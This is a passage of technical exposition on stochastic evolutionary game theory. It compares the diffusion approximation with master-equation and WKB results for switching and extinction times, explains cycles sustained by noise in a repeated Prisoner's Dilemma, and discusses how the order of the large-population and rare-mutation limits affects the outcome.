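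The lower mix is more durable because selection in this Moran process depends on payoff differences relative to the average payoff. B-players earn 0.5 more than A-players when a quarter of the population uses A, and A-players earn 0.5 more when three quarters do. The average payoff is 2.1 in the first case and 3.1 in the second, so the same difference has a weaker effect in the second. Under pairwise comparison, only payoff differences would matter, so the distribution would be symmetric and the population would spend half its time on each side.

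Two update rules can have the same deterministic equation but different long-run outcomes. Sandholm compares two rules for deciding whether to imitate another player. Under the first, players consider only their own payoff, and under the second, only the other player's. Both rules lead to the replicator equation, but in certain coordination games the first selects the equilibrium with the higher payoff and the second selects the safer one. The outcomes can differ because the deterministic equation contains only the difference T⁺ − T⁻, while the stationary distribution depends on the ratio T⁺/T⁻.

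### How well the diffusion approximation predicts jumps

A stochastic differential equation does jump between stable mixes, but it may do so at the wrong rate. Its formula for the switching time is the same except that it replaces ln r, where r is the ratio of the two transition probabilities, by 2(r − 1)/(r + 1). The two expressions are close only if r is near one:

| Ratio r | Master equation, ln r | Diffusion, 2(r − 1)/(r + 1) |
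|---|---|---|
| 1.08 | 0.0770 | 0.0769 |
| 2.72 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 1.64 |

In DeVille and Galiardi's example, the ratio never exceeds about 1.08 between the lower mix and the unstable point, so the approximation is very good. With 1,000 individuals, they could not distinguish the two predictions. Near the mutation rate at which the upper mix disappears, both predictions did not match the simulated time, because the distribution no longer had sharp peaks.

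Stronger selection makes the diffusion approximation's error serious, because the population size Z multiplies the error in the exponent. In Black and colleagues' coexistence game, with payoffs of 2 and 1, β = 1 and negligible mutation, the time the population takes to become uniform grows as $e^{0.250Z}$, but the diffusion approximation gives $e^{0.240Z}$. The approximation therefore underestimates the exponential factor 2.7-fold for 100 individuals and more than 17,000-fold for 1,000.

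In *Large Fluctuations and Fixation in Evolutionary Games*, Assaf and Mobilia (2010) avoid this error by approximating the solution of the master equation instead of the equation itself. They use the Wentzel-Kramers-Brillouin (WKB) method, writing the probability of a configuration as $e^{-ZS(x)}$ times a slowly varying factor and solving for S. Its results agree very well with their simulations at selection strengths where the Fokker-Planck equation does poorly.

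The same problem occurs in models outside game theory. *Extinction times for birth-death processes* finds it in a model of infection, and Yu and Li (2017) find it in a model of a population with limited resources in *Applications of WKB and Fokker-Planck methods in analyzing population extinction*. In one of Yu and Li's cases, the exponent for the time to extinction is 0.67 per unit of carrying capacity, but the Fokker-Planck value is 0.59. Even at a capacity of 100, the Fokker-Planck exponential factor is about 2,500 times too small. They explain that a diffusion accurately describes the many small, frequent changes that make up fluctuations near a stable point, but not the long run of unlikely events required for extinction.

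### Cycles sustained by noise

Chance can also keep a population cycling when the deterministic equation predicts that it will settle down. Bladon, Galla and McKane (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation*, study a Prisoner's Dilemma that each pair plays for ten rounds. Some players always cooperate, some always defect, and the rest play tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Tit-for-tat players lose a small part of their payoff, 0.8 per opponent, for remembering that move.

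The deterministic equation has two thresholds in μ, the total probability that an offspring has a different strategy from its parent. Below about μ = 0.003, the only stable rest point is close to full defection. Between 0.003 and 0.01, a mix of all three strategies is also stable. Above 0.01, the mix is the only stable rest point, and over much of this range the solution spirals into it with shrinking swings between cooperation and defection.

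In a finite population the swings continue. Every update moves the population slightly off the rest point, and the population starts spiralling back. Before it arrives, further random changes have pushed it away again. To calculate the result, Bladon and colleagues write each share as its rest-point value plus $\xi/\sqrt Z$ and keep the leading terms, which gives

$$\frac{d\boldsymbol\xi}{dt}=\mathbf J\,\boldsymbol\xi+\boldsymbol\eta(t).$$

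Here **J** is the matrix of derivatives of the deterministic equation at the rest point, and **η** is noise whose strength depends on the transition probabilities. If **J** has eigenvalues −λ ± iω, a disturbance rotates at frequency ω while shrinking at rate λ. The noise contains all frequencies equally, but the population responds most strongly to those near ω.

For 12,000 individuals and μ = 0.02, the predicted spectrum peaks clearly at a frequency of about 0.05, and simulations match it almost perfectly. One cycle lasts about 126 time units, or 1.5 million steps. The calculation needs only two-by-two matrices, while the transition matrix for the full chain would have about 500 million nonzero entries.

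The size of the swings falls as 1/√Z but grows as λ approaches zero. Bladon and colleagues estimate that for some parameters the swings remain comparable in size to the strategies' average shares in populations of up to about 10,000. At the same mutation rate, pairwise comparison with the Fermi function produces larger and faster cycles than the Moran process because it is closer to the threshold at which the mix becomes unstable.

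An observer who watches for much less than one cycle could easily draw the wrong conclusion, because unconditional cooperators may be the most common type throughout that period even if they are not on average. The stationary distribution would give the correct averages, but it would not reveal the cycle, because it leaves out the order in which the population visits the configurations. To see the cycle, one has to combine the distribution with the transition probabilities and calculate the net flows, as in the game of rock-paper-scissors with two players.

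### Why the order of limits matters

The deterministic equation assumes that Z is very large for a given μ, and the rare-mutation chain assumes that μ is very small for a given Z. The two give opposite answers in a coexistence game, even though many applications have both a large population and rare mutation and so might seem to suit either one.

In Black and colleagues' coexistence game, a uniform population waits about 1/μ steps for a mutant, while an even split lasts for a time that grows roughly as $e^{\beta Z/4}$ before chance ends it. The population spends most of its time in whichever state lasts longer. With β = 1 and μ = 10⁻¹⁴, a population of Z = 100 is uniform about 96% of the time, while a population of Z = 200 spends several billion times as long near the even split as in uniform configurations.

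If μ goes to zero first, the wait for a mutant becomes longer than the wait for chance to eliminate a strategy at every population size, and the limit contains only uniform configurations. If Z goes to infinity first, the wait for chance to eliminate a strategy becomes longer, and the limit is the mixture. Sandholm credits this observation to Binmore and Samuelson and proves a precise version for two-strategy games with imitation. The two orders always give different limits when neither uniform configuration is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player gains by switching alone. In an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, both orders lead to full defection.

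This result depends on imitation, which cannot bring back a strategy that nobody uses. *Orders of limits for stationary distributions, stochastic dominance, and stochastic stability* (Sandholm, 2010) considers players who usually choose the better strategy, whether or not anyone is using it, and sometimes make mistakes. For two strategies, both orders of limits then give the same outcome. The 2012 paper shows that the same is true under imitation if each strategy has at least one individual who always plays it, because there is then always somebody to copy.

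Binmore and Samuelson argue that the large-population limit suits economic life better because experiments and mistakes are common there, whereas genetic mutations may be rare enough for the rare-mutation limit. This is a reasonable starting point, but a modeller who knows Z, μ and β can compare the two waiting times directly.

*The Stabilisation of Equilibria in Evolutionary Game Dynamics through Mutation* (2019) shows that as μ goes to zero, the rest points of the deterministic equation approach Nash equilibria of the game. Which equilibrium they approach can depend on the mix of strategies that mutation favours, and in some games no equilibrium is the limit for every mix.

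### The case for the deterministic equation

When a large population has one strongly attracting mix of strategies, the deterministic equation gives nearly everything a modeller needs with very little computation. The rest point of 0.232, for example, came from solving a quadratic equation. For eight strategies, a computer can solve the seven independent equations in a fraction of a second, while the full chain for 100 individuals would have 26 billion configurations.

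The equation also shows how the answer depends on the parameters. In DeVille and Galiardi's model, the formula for the stable mixes shows that they move closer together as μ rises, and it gives the value of μ at which one of them vanishes. Finding this from stationary distributions would require computing them for many values of μ and looking for the change. In a population of moderate size, the change would also be blurred, because the peaks widen and merge gradually.

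The deterministic equation also describes the path a population takes over time. In the donation game example, if everyone cooperates at first, the equation predicts that cooperation falls to 50% after 5.0 updates per individual and to 30% after 9.4. Near the rest point, deviations halve about every 1.9 updates per individual. The stationary distribution doesn't include this information because it is the same for every starting point. The master equation can also give the path, but it requires updating the probability of every configuration at every step.

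Stability is also easier to determine from the equation. A peak in the stationary distribution at full cooperation may mean that selection favours cooperation there, or only that the population stays there until a mutant appears. The sign of g(x) next to that configuration distinguishes the two. At a mixed rest point, the eigenvalues of the matrix of derivatives show whether the population returns directly or in a spiral, and a spiral is a reason to look for cycles sustained by noise.

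Before relying on the equation for long-run shares, a modeller can easily check for other stable rest points or cycles by solving it from many starting points, which will usually reveal them. It is also easy to check whether the standard deviation from the variance formula is small compared with the distance from the rest point to the nearest edge. In the donation game example, that distance is 1.7 standard deviations for 20 individuals and 3.9 for 100.
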